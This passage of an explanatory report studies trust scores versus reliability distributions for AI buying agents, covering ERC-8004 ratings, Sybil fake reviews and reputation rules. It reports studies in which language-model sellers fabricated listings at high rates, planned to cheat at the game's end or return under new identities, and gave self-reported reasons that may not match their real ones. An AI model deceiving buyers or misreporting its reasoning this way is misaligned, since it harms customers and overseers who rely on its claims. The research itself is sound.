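But each dot in the bus study stood for a possible outcome, the arrival time on one trip, while each dot in the newcomer's plot stands for a possible long-run success rate. People may not read the two in the same way. A dotplot of outcomes for a single translation would look the same for both providers, with 16 good dots and four bad ones, so the plot of success rates might put a reader off the newcomer for no good reason. The bus study applies more directly to choices such as picking a courier by its likely delivery times.

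### Supervising a buying agent

A person supervising a buying agent mostly sees choices the agent has already made. The study of delivery companies is closest to this situation, since the students also judged a ranking they had not produced. A supervisor who sees only the agent's own scores or reasons will probably approve too many purchases, and a high approval rate would then be poor evidence that the agent chooses well. To check the agent's choices, a company could have the supervisor review some purchases again with the providers' full records or the results of the finished jobs.

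A supervisor can decide whether to approve a single purchase from the probability of success and the stakes, but also needs the evidence counts to decide whether the agent should try more newcomers.

The people in these experiments were making their own choices as shoppers or bus passengers, not supervising a buying agent. They may have paid more attention than an employee would after approving dozens of purchases that day.

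### How language models weigh ratings and counts

If the buying agent is a language model, it also has to read trust data. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and had models choose one of eight products. They randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions to measure how much each affected the choice. Raising a product's rating by 0.1 stars increased its chance of selection from 10% to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1.

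The number of reviews had a much smaller effect. According to the published estimates, doubling it influenced each of the three models' choices about as much as adding 0.06 stars to the rating. Having 98 reviews instead of three would therefore count for about 0.3 stars. If a success earns five stars and a failure one, the veteran averages 4.2 and the newcomer 5.0, so a model with these weights would choose the newcomer more than nine times out of ten. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the ratings and counts in the experiment, but it suggests that the models could make the same mistake as human shoppers.

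The estimates also can't show whether the models use review counts correctly. The statistical model adds the same bonus each time the review count doubles, whether the average rating is good or bad. But for a provider with a poor record, more evidence should lower the estimate. One success in five jobs gives a posterior mean of 0.29, while 100 in 500 gives 0.20. To tell whether a shopping model makes this adjustment or just favours popular products, researchers would have to measure whether the effect of the rating depends on the count.

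A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices, although position isn't evidence of quality. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had the same effect as giving it 19 times as many reviews. The equivalent was four times as many reviews for GPT-4.1 and twice as many for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position still had a strong effect when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of data and when they told the models to ignore position.

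In another test, the eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models in the study made fewer errors. A larger gap in ratings also reduced errors.

Other experiments also found that ratings carry a lot of weight. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reported that agents from several model families treated ratings as nearly decisive, and that ratings affected their choices much more than people's, even though De Langhe and colleagues found that ratings are often a poor guide to quality. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among Amazon sellers, which is closer to choosing a provider. The models generally gave the most weight to rating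 and price, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price than the other models did, and Mistral-Nemo gave more to ratings and the percentage of positive feedback.

Wording can change a model's choice even when the numbers stay the same. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) described one product with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and a matching product with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They raised the price of the first until a model chose it only half the time. The resulting premium was one of the largest in the study, where premiums for six strong cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A marketplace could likewise report the veteran's record as 79 good jobs out of 98 or as 19 bad jobs out of 98, and a model might be more willing to hire the veteran after reading the first version.

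### Acting on a stated probability

An agent that receives a probability of success still has to weigh it against the possible gain and loss. For example, an agent that would gain 100 from a good translation and lose 900 from a bad one should not hire a translator it trusts at 0.80.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on decisions with this structure. Each model read a description of a case and estimated the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. It then read the same description along with how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, estimated the probability again and chose whether to act. The researchers checked this choice against the second estimate.

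When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted their own probabilities. The probabilities also shifted once costs appeared, by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence about the event was the same. An agent with this weakness might change its estimate of a translator's reliability just because the contract was expensive.

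Asking the models to reason step by step reduced contradictions to 5% to 8% of decisions for three of the six. Training on examples of correct decisions reduced them to under 2% for the same three models on familiar kinds of problems, but helped less when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. Yamin and colleagues describe the largest current models as imperfect but fairly coherent, so contradictions are mainly a concern for companies that run small models to save money or keep data private.

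Without training, the small models were also bad at noticing missing costs. The researchers removed one or both costs from half of the cases and asked which were missing, if any. Answering directly, the untrained models were right only 11% to 43% of the time. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. An agent given a trust score of 0.80 but not the stakes should ask about them before hiring anyone, and an untrained small model will often fail to do so.

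A model's choice may also depend on whether it reads a probability or a list of past results. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles. Some descriptions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. The researchers compared the choices with those of an ideal agent that maximises expected payoff.

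Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like the ideal agent, with correlations of 0.86 or more. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people. The figure for people is low partly because the researchers picked gambles to bring out departures from the ideal.

Replacing stated odds with past payoffs changed the choices of the leading reasoning models only moderately, but it moved those of conversational models much further from the ideal. Some of this change may be reasonable. In one example, the description states a 70% chance of winning while the list contains 15 wins in 20, so a reader of the list could reasonably expect 75%. Still, conversational models seem to choose better with a calculated probability than with a ledger of results, even though the ledger is better for tracing or challenging a score.

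Labels such as "very reliable" need no calculation, but the reader has to interpret them as intended. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how language models interpret words for probability. Most models ranked the words in the same order as people do and translated fairly consistently between words and numbers. A few were no more consistent than chance, so an agent that received only labels from one of them would learn very little.

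### Counting by a model, calculating by code

A system can have a language model judge what happened and ordinary code calculate the trust score. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiations among five agents. In each game, the agents had up to 15 rounds to agree on a project, and a deal needed the support of four of the five. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The same agents played 20 games in a row, and each carried only its trust scores for the others from one game to the next.

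In one version of the experiment, the model read the transcript after each game and counted every other agent's positive and negative actions. Keeping a commitment was positive, for example, while rejecting an option after demanding it was negative. Code converted each pair of counts into shares, added them to the old evidence with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and calculated the posterior mean. The agents saw only this mean, not the evidence totals behind it.

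Converting counts into shares gives every game the same weight, so one long game can't dominate the score, but it also discards the number of actions in each game. An agent with 79 positive and 19 negative actions in the first game would score (0.81 + 1)/3, or 0.60. An agent with three positive actions and no negative ones in that game would score (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67, so the agent with the shorter record would rank first again.

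Even so, the agents scored the saboteur below every honest agent in about 90% to 95% of assessments in the main setting. Two other methods, in which the language model also calculated the trust score, did better with one model and worse with the other. Only the Beta method stayed above 89% in every condition.

Identifying the saboteur did not by itself lead to more deals. The researchers also tested giving agents instructions on how to use trust in proposals and votes. For Grok 4.1 Fast, in a setting where one of the honest agents bargained especially hard, the Beta method gave these results.

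| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 35.5% |
| The same scores, plus instructions | 66.0% |
| Scores formed and used with instructions | 68.5% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, plus instructions | 49.0% |
| Random scores, plus instructions | 55.5% |

The second and third rows use the same trust scores, so the gain of 30.5 percentage points came from telling the agents what to do with them. Instructions helped much less when the scores contained no information (last two rows), so the agents needed both instructions and informative scores. In a setting with two hard bargainers, the same instructions added only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

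Many negotiations failed because one honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest agent could have accepted. The honest agent usually identified whom to distrust, but rarely recognised that the saboteur's vote made its own vote decisive. Low trust also led agents to reject offers that were good for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's trust estimates were often more accurate than Grok's, yet instructions changed the agreement rate with Gemini by no more than four points. The Gemini agent ignored or set aside its trust scores in most of the votes where its rejection blocked a deal.

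Sarker and colleagues did not test whether the agents would have negotiated better with the evidence totals. The totals would probably have added little, because all five agents played every game and so had records of similar length. They could matter more in a market with newcomers. Under the Beta method, the saboteur's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that a newcomer with no record would receive, so an agent that saw only the score could easily confuse the saboteur with a newcomer.

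### What each form leaves out

Suppose that 20 of the veteran's 98 jobs were rush jobs, and that 15 of these went badly, compared with only four of the other 78. The score is still 0.80. It is easy to read, and the reliability distribution, Beta(80, 20), shows that there is little doubt about the average, but neither shows why the veteran sometimes fails.

Someone writing an argument could state the cause in one sentence: the veteran does ordinary work well but usually fails at rush jobs. That sentence is more useful to a chooser than a more precise average. Separate counts would give the chooser an estimated 94% chance of success on an ordinary job and 27% on a rush job.

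But a reader of the sentence alone cannot tell how many rush jobs the veteran has done. The sentence would also be true if the veteran had done only four and failed at three. The expected success rate for rush jobs would then be 33%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.09, and the failures might have been bad luck.

The algorithms for FIRE and TRAVOS derive each sentence of an explanation from the calculation that produced the score, so the reasons they give are the real ones, even when incomplete. A language model's explanation of its own judgment may not give the real reasons. In the negotiation study, one group of agents chose their own criteria for trust and reported how much weight they gave to each. About 30% of the weight moved to different kinds of criteria from one game to the next. Sarker and colleagues point out that the reported weights show what the agents said they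 considered, which may not be what determined their judgments. If such an agent tells its supervisor that it rejected the veteran because of late rush jobs, the supervisor would still have to look at those jobs to know whether that was the reason.

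## How does each form hold up when providers try to raise their ratings?

Most of the calculations so far assume that ratings come from real customers and that providers don't react to them. But a provider that wants more work may rate itself under other names, or do good work only until it gets a job worth cheating on. A distribution offers some protection against fake ratings when there are few of them, but can make the problem worse when there are many.

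### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and any address can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rating consists of a signed whole number, the number of decimal places to apply to it, and two free-text tags for what it measures. For example, 9,975 with two decimal places and the tag "uptime" means 99.75% uptime. The rater can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment.

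The registry has no official score. To get one, a program chooses which raters and tags to include, and the registry returns the mean of the matching ratings. The built-in summary is a single score, but the individual ratings are public, so anyone could calculate a distribution instead.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on all the ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 of them. It concludes that the registry can't yet serve as a trust signal.

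One reason is that the numbers have no common scale. The standard lets raters put star ratings, yes-or-no answers, response times and dollar amounts in the same field. Even a single tag can mix scales. On Ethereum, 19 ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5, because some raters scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. A histogram would show the two groups that the mean hides, but an agent converting these ratings into good and bad outcomes would still have to guess whether a 4 was excellent or terrible.

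The mean is also easy to move. The standard allows ratings as high as 10³⁸, so a single one can outweigh any realistic number of honest ratings. Capping ratings at 100 would not solve the problem, because most agents have few ratings. For tags that seem to use a 0-to-100 scale, one more top rating would be enough to raise the median agent's mean to 90 on each of the three blockchains.

The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues could trace payments to some individual agents on Base, and the median agent in that group had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there.

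### Who gives the ratings

The rule against rating one's own agent applies only to particular addresses, so an owner can get around it by using another address. To find Sybil identities, which are multiple identities run by one party, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same address. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

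Shared funding is only indirect evidence of coordination. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may also have a common source, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. But the largest groups also rated long series of agents with similar scores and the same tags, which looks more like automation than customers' opinions. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

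Removing the flagged ratings leaves 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. Among agents that still have ratings, the median score falls by 11 points on Ethereum but rises by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged reviewers did not always raise scores.

The ratings also come from few sources. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents registered there, 645 of them from a single address. That address may belong to an honest service that automatically checks whether agents respond, but its ratings could still all contain the same mistake, so a chooser should not count them as 645 independent opinions.

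### Fake reports about the newcomer

A distribution based on good and bad outcomes would have prevented some of this damage. Each report adds at most one to a count, so no single report can outweigh thousands of others. The prior also limits the effect of a first report. A provider whose only report is a fake success has a success ratio of 1.00 but a posterior mean of 0.67, with 90% of its reliability distribution between 0.22 and 0.97.

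This protection fails when there are many fake reports. Suppose the newcomer does only half its jobs well but was lucky with its first three. It then adds good reports from Sybil identities, which the chooser counts as real.

| Fake good reports | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Lower end of 90% interval | Apparent chance that the success rate is 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 6% |
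| 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.006% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | practically zero |

With 100 fake reports, the chooser is almost certain of a wrong estimate. The mean alone would have misled it too, but the narrow distribution also removes its reasons to be careful. A cautious chooser might hire only providers whose 90% interval lies entirely above 0.70. This rule accepts the veteran, whose interval starts at 0.73. It rejects the newcomer with an honest record but accepts it with ten fake reports.

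The false certainty created by fake reports also discourages the chooser from checking. Before the fake reports, a sample page from the newcomer was worth paying for because a bad page would have led the chooser to pick the veteran. After ten fake reports, a bad page lowers the newcomer's mean only to 0.875, which is still above the veteran's 0.80. The page can no longer change the decision, so the chooser has no reason to order it.

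Fake reports also make the chooser slower to learn from its own experience. If the newcomer's record were honest, its first failure would put it behind the veteran. With 100 fake reports, it would stay ahead for more than 60 real jobs if those jobs alternated between good and bad.

The error is counting the reports as independent, and a chooser can avoid it by allowing for fakes. Suppose the chooser thinks there is an even chance that a batch of ten reports comes from one party that would praise the newcomer whatever it did. Given the newcomer's three successes, the probability of ten more real successes is 4/14, or 0.29, whereas fake reports would certainly all be good. After reading ten good reports, the chooser should put the chance that they are real at only 22%, and the newcomer's mean rises to 0.83. A batch of 100 good reports would be even more likely to be fake and would raise the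 mean only to 0.81.

This calculation needs the number of reports, so a score alone isn't enough. It also needs a correct assumption about how fakers behave, the same difficulty Muller and Schweitzer found with lying witnesses. Discounting each witness by its past accuracy helps little here, because a new address has no past reports to check.

### Proposed changes to the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a unit and a range for each tag, and one official tag for overall ratings. They would replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme ratings), and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues also want ratings tied to a verifiable payment or task, a cost for rating that rises with the rating's influence, and a default filter that groups reviewers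 by funding source or verified identity. They recommend that the standard separate working agents from reserved names. They did not test these changes.

The researchers disclosed their findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard and incorporated its feedback, but the paper doesn't describe that feedback. The specification already warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil identities. It leaves scoring to outside services, which are expected to develop ways of judging reviewers. Keeping the registry simple is a reasonable design choice, but a program that uses the built-in mean before such services exist gets very little protection.

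Of the proposed changes, limiting how much each funding source counts seems the most useful against Sybil identities. If all 100 fake reports about the newcomer came from one source and counted as one report, the newcomer's mean would rise only to 0.83. A median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but flagged reviewers supplied 96.3% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 92.6% on Base, so they would usually determine the median too. A median also summarizes good and bad outcomes poorly, since it is "good" for any provider that succeeds more than half the time.

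Requiring proof of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but a provider can still post them by paying itself. Requiring a deposit from raters would discourage fakers more, but an honest customer who has spent 70 cents may then not bother to leave a rating.

Another approach limits losses without trying to clean up the ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment goes through only if a chain of agents with enough unused trust connects the payer to the provider. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a group of fraudsters, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any time. The fraudsters can't raise that limit by adding thousands of identities, because honest agents haven't extended any trust to the new ones. After a bad job, the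 trust that supported the payment is used up.

In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit. Like EigenTrust, the system needs some trusted agents to start from, and a new provider pays one of them to get its first link. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for purchases of a few cents.

### Providers that earn trust and then cheat

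A provider can also mislead a chooser with an entirely real record. Suppose it does 100 small jobs well and then fails every later job on purpose. Before the first failure, the chooser's distribution is Beta(101, 1), the same as if the provider had done one real job and got 99 fake reports. The posterior mean doesn't fall below 0.80 until the 25th failure, while the newcomer's would fall below it after one. A distribution that weights all outcomes equally therefore gives the most protection to providers with the longest good records.

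A forgetting factor makes the chooser react faster. With a factor of 0.9, two failures bring the mean below 0.80, but three good jobs then raise it back above 0.80. Neither method helps if the provider cheats once on a very large job and disappears. To guard against that, the chooser needs a safeguard on the current job, such as a check before payment. MiniRep's check of each answer before the vote is a similar safeguard.

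Cheating before leaving is an old problem. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2004) models eBay sellers who make less effort after their first negative rating. In this model, sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and possibly return under a new name. According to a later version of the paper, negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when a provider gains more from cheating than from keeping its reputation. Their model represents reputation with two numbers, the score and the depth of the record behind it. Customers give a provider more business when either number is higher. In each period, the provider can work honestly for a fee or take part of the money entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation.

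In their baseline example, the fee is 6% of the provider's current business and a cheat can take 70%. Suppose income in the next period is worth 90% as much to the provider as income now. If its reputation changes very slowly, all its honest fees, present and future, are worth

$$\frac{0.06}{1-0.9} = 0.60$$

of its current business, which is less than the 0.70 it can take at once. After allowing for the cost of starting again, cheating pays once the provider's business exceeds about 45% of the maximum. Of two providers with the same score of 0.80, the one with a short record may therefore stay honest while the one with a long record cheats, because customers trust it with more money. If income in the next period is worth 95% as much as income now, honest fees are worth 1.20 times current business, and honesty pays at every level.

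A longer record of past jobs can make a chooser more certain about a provider, but it can also make the provider more tempted to cheat. A reliability distribution reflects only the first effect. A chooser can allow for the second by limiting how quickly job sizes grow with the provider's record.

Gatta and colleagues also consider deposits that a provider loses if it cheats. In their numerical solutions, larger deposits generally narrowed the range of records at which cheating was worthwhile. But deposits tie up money, and honest providers in the model respond by putting less effort into quality. Cheating was also generally less attractive when the provider had to start again under a new identity than when it kept part of its old record. A system that counts a fraud as one more failure is close to letting the provider keep part of its record, since the veteran's mean would hardly change.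 It would be better to record fraud separately from ordinary failures.

Fixed simulations don't reveal these problems because their providers don't react to the trust model. Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed measuring how a reputation system responds to a provider that tries to maximise its own gain, and used four criteria to do this for well-known models.

### When less detail is better

If a provider chooses how hard to work, buyers may gain nothing from a long record. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, found that publishing only a seller's latest rating can sustain as much effort as publishing a longer record. He assumed that buyers already know the seller's costs and ability but observe its effort only imperfectly, and that the seller chooses between two levels of effort, the lower of which is worthless to buyers.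 In an earlier working paper, *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, he studied similar markets in which each sale has a good or a bad outcome.

A longer record may not give providers more reason to work carefully. Suppose careful work costs a translator 10 per job and raises the chance of a good rating from 50% to 90%. Careful work is worthwhile only if a good rating brings in at least 25 (10/0.40) more in later income than a bad one. Buyers who see only the latest rating can provide this by paying 25 more for the next job after a good rating. Buyers who see the last ten ratings can provide it by paying 2.50 more for each of the next ten jobs. If the translator doesn't mind waiting, its incentive is the same in both cases.

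Some loss is unavoidable in both cases. Even a careful translator gets a bad rating 10% of the time, and buyers have a reason to pay less after one only if they expect less careful work.

The argument doesn't apply when buyers are still learning what a provider can do. If the veteran's last job went well, a buyer who saw only the latest ratings would estimate a success rate of 0.67 for both translators and know far less about the veteran than it could learn from the full record.

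*Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) models one long-lived seller dealing with an endless series of buyers, who think the seller may be a type that always behaves the same way, such as always supplying high quality. Buyers can't see past ratings, but a central system has access to them all and publishes a grade according to a fixed rule.

If buyers could see the whole history, they would eventually learn the seller's type, and an ordinary seller's reputation would fade. Ekmekci showed that a rating system with a limited number of grades can prevent this, letting the seller keep almost the full benefit of a good reputation indefinitely. Hiding information doesn't help if buyers are sure from the start that the seller is ordinary.

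The Beta distribution has a related weakness. The longer a provider's record, the less one failure lowers the distribution's mean, so an established provider has less to lose from careless work than a new one. A badge for providers with no failures in their last 20 jobs would give established providers a reason to do every job carefully. But a provider that succeeds 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of holding the badge at any given time, so the badge would be a poor guide to ability.

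ERC-8004 doesn't meet Ekmekci's assumptions. Its ratings are public, so no operator can hide the history behind a grade, and sellers can cheaply replace their identities. Coarse grades are more practical on a platform that keeps detailed records private and verifies sellers' identities.

### Markets of language-model agents

These economic models assume that a seller works out how its behaviour affects its future income, which a language model may not do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and competed for sales. The platform could not check the products and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. Even when instructed to be honest, the models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure.

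The researchers designed a rule that lowers a seller's reputation $r$, between 0 and 1, by

$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau) ,$$

where $D$ is the seller's complaint rate and $c$ sets the overall severity. The allowance $\tau$, about 0.075 in the experiments, forgives the complaints that an honest seller would expect to get by mistake. The factor $\lambda$, about 3.6, makes penalties heavier for sellers with high reputations, because buyers check their claims less. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a reputation of 0.9 loses about twice as much as one with 0.3.

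They compared this rule with several others, including a Beta posterior mean over the seller's whole history, in which a long clean record dilutes recent complaints. Their rule gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four language models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under it, compared with 96% under the Beta rule.

Part of the difference comes from mistaken complaints. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest seller's posterior mean settles near 0.95. The new rule allows for such mistakes, but a Beta model could too, and the new rule also produces a single score. This comparison therefore doesn't show that scores are better than distributions. The Beta rule also did about as well as the new one against a seller told to exploit the allowance for mistakes. The paper leaves colluding merchants to future work. Rivals could file false complaints,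 and the heavier penalties would then hurt the sellers with the best reputations most.

The penalty alone barely changed what the language models wrote. They became much more honest only when each drop in their score came with a reminder to reconsider their recent behaviour. Explaining in every prompt how fabrication, reputation and sales are linked was much less effective. A rule that would make a rational seller honest may therefore have little effect on a language model that doesn't connect its lost sales with its false claims.

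Language models can also plan to exploit a reputation system without being told to. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers. A seller earned 4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and 6 for selling a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers could see how many good and bad ratings each seller had, which is enough to calculate a Beta distribution.

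When asked about their plans, all the sellers said they intended to exploit the end of the game, when their reputations would no longer matter. About 63% said they intended to return under a new identity, and 43% to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. The sellers did not necessarily carry out these plans. A more precise estimate of past behaviour would not remove any of these opportunities.

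The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge a claim, and a seller caught lying about a high-quality product lost 8. Lying then pays less than honest high-quality work if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of the lies. Over five runs, misrepresented sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, although total sales rose. Buyers and sellers were both better off. When sellers faced messages about a price war, warrants hardly reduced deception, and there were 8.0 misrepresented sales with warrants and 9.8 without.

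A warrant can protect a buyer who hires the newcomer, because it doesn't depend on a long record. But a challenge in the simulation always revealed the true quality, whereas in a dispute over a translation, someone would have to read both texts and decide who was right.

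## Can one system compute a distribution and still show a single number?

A system can store a provider's evidence counts and publish only a summary of them. Jøsang and Ismail proposed this in 2002, with a rating centre that kept two totals and published a rescaled mean. Several recent designs for AI agents do much the same, but they publish different summaries, and the choice of summary can change which provider a customer picks.

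### Summaries of the same counts

With a uniform prior, the records of the two translators give the following results.

| Published summary | Veteran | Newcomer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
| Mean with count | 0.80 from 98 jobs | 0.80 from 3 jobs | up to the reader |
| 5% lower bound | 0.73 | 0.47 | veteran |
| Mean minus three standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.31 | veteran |
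| 95% upper bound | 0.86 | 0.99 | newcomer |
| 90% interval | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.99 | up to the reader |
| Tier ("trusted" from 20 jobs and a mean of 0.75) | trusted | new | veteran |

The 5% lower bound is a cautious score because the chooser sees only a 5% chance that the true success rate is below it. For the newcomer, the chance that the rate is below $x$ is $x^4$. This equals 0.05 when $x$ is 0.47 and 0.95 when $x$ is 0.99, so the newcomer's lower and upper bounds are 0.47 and 0.99.

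A customer with one large contract and little faith in the prior may reasonably rank by the lower bound and hire the veteran. A customer with a hundred documents has more to gain from finding out how good the newcomer is, and ranking by the upper bound puts the newcomer first. No single published number can serve both customers, because they need opposite rankings.

Customers can't work out the posterior mean from the lower bound. A translator with nine successes and no failures has a lower bound of 0.74, almost the same as the veteran's 0.73, so a customer who saw only the lower bounds would think the two were about equal. But the first translator's posterior mean is 0.91, which makes it clearly the better choice for a small one-off job.

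A program can recover the evidence counts from a mean with a count, or from an interval if the system publishes enough decimal places. A tier is easy to act on but loses the most information, since a provider with 20 jobs and one with 2,000 can have the same label.

### What a lower bound costs honest newcomers

Suppose a translator has 60 successes and 40 failures. Its lower bound is 0.52, so it ranks above the newcomer, whose lower bound is 0.47, even though the chooser expects the translator to do 60% of jobs well and the newcomer to do 80%. If the prior is right, customers who follow this ranking get about 20 fewer successes per 100 jobs.

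Six more successes in a row would raise the newcomer's lower bound to 0.74, just above the veteran's. One failure along the way would raise the total number of successes it needs from nine to 14. The newcomer can add successes only if somebody hires it. If all customers choose by the lower bound, the veteran would have to fail nearly 50 jobs in a row before the newcomer got another job.

Dishonest newcomers can get around this by buying fake good reports. Ten such reports raise the newcomer's mean only from 0.80 to 0.93 but its lower bound from 0.47 to 0.81. At the median price in the ERC-8004 registry, the ten would cost about 55 cents in total on Ethereum and much less elsewhere. A marketplace that publishes lower bounds therefore gives new providers an extra reason to buy ratings.

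If the marketplace uses a milder penalty and subtracts only one standard deviation from the mean, the veteran scores 0.76, the newcomer 0.64 and the mediocre translator 0.55. The veteran still ranks first, but the newcomer now ranks above the mediocre translator, which fails 40% of its jobs.

### TrueSkill's displayed score

*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes how Microsoft's Xbox Live stores each player's skill as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but displays a single cautious score, $\mu - 3\sigma$. The system doesn't use this score to find opponents. A new player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, so the displayed score is 0. Players work their way up from there, and only those whose high skill is nearly certain reach the top of the leaderboard. Herbrich and colleagues call the displayed score the 1% lower quantile,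 although only about 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than three standard deviations below the mean.

To pair players $i$ and $j$, the service uses the whole distribution. It rates the quality of a match as

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}} \; \exp\left( -\frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{2\,(2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)} \right) ,$$

where $\beta$, set to 25/6, is how much a player's performance varies from game to game. Suppose a regular player has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1, and therefore a displayed score of 22. Two possible opponents both have a displayed score of 0. One is new, and the other is an experienced but weak player with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The match quality is 0.57 with the new player and 0.001 with the weak one, so the service would pair the regular with the new player despite the identical scores.

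As a result, a low displayed score doesn't keep new players from getting games. In a test on data from the game Halo 2, even players with very few games mostly got fair one-on-one matches, with a chance of winning between 35% and 65%. Herbrich and colleagues point out that an even match also has the least predictable result, so it provides the most information about both players.

Translation customers want the translator most likely to succeed, not one whose result is hard to predict, so ordinary demand won't give newcomers the jobs they need. The marketplace would have to send newcomers some work deliberately, for instance by reserving a share of small jobs for providers with short records.

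A marketplace could also try to learn more from each job. According to Microsoft, the later TrueSkill 2 identifies a new player's skill much faster because it uses players' individual scores as well as their teams' final standings. Similarly, a marketplace could grade each chapter of a translation, but it should not count each chapter as a separate job, because the results would not be independent.

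The displayed score also changed how people played. Players often saw it as a reward or punishment, and some tried to protect or raise it by no longer playing, choosing their opponents carefully or cheating. A provider with a good published score might likewise turn down difficult jobs.

There is little evidence on how well such a score works for language-model agents. When Zhang and colleagues used it to select agents for a vote, at least one malicious answer entered the vote on 55% of attacked maths tasks, compared with 31% when they used a Beta mean. However, their version of TrueSkill used only the answers' ranking, while the Beta method used each answer's estimated quality, so the comparison doesn't show whether subtracting the uncertainty helped or hurt.

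### Cairn's score, confidence and reasons

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a working service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. A rating is a score from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection only. Cairn adds the ratings to a Beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1), and every three days without new ratings halve the weight of the existing evidence. If $n$ is the evidence that remains and $m$ is the posterior mean, Cairn calculates

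$$\text{confidence } c = \frac{n}{n+3}, \qquad \text{score} = c\,m + (1-c) \times 0.5 .$$

An entity without ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. The confidence distinguishes it from one with many ratings and an average score. Anyone who looks up an entity gets both numbers, but Cairn leaves entities with a confidence below 0.3 out of its recommendations.

If all their ratings had full weight and had just come in, the two translators would fare as follows.

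| Days without new ratings | Veteran's score (confidence) | Newcomer's score (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 (0.97) | 0.65 (0.50) |
| 3 | 0.78 (0.94) | 0.57 (0.33) |
| 21 | 0.52 (0.20) | 0.50 (0.01) |

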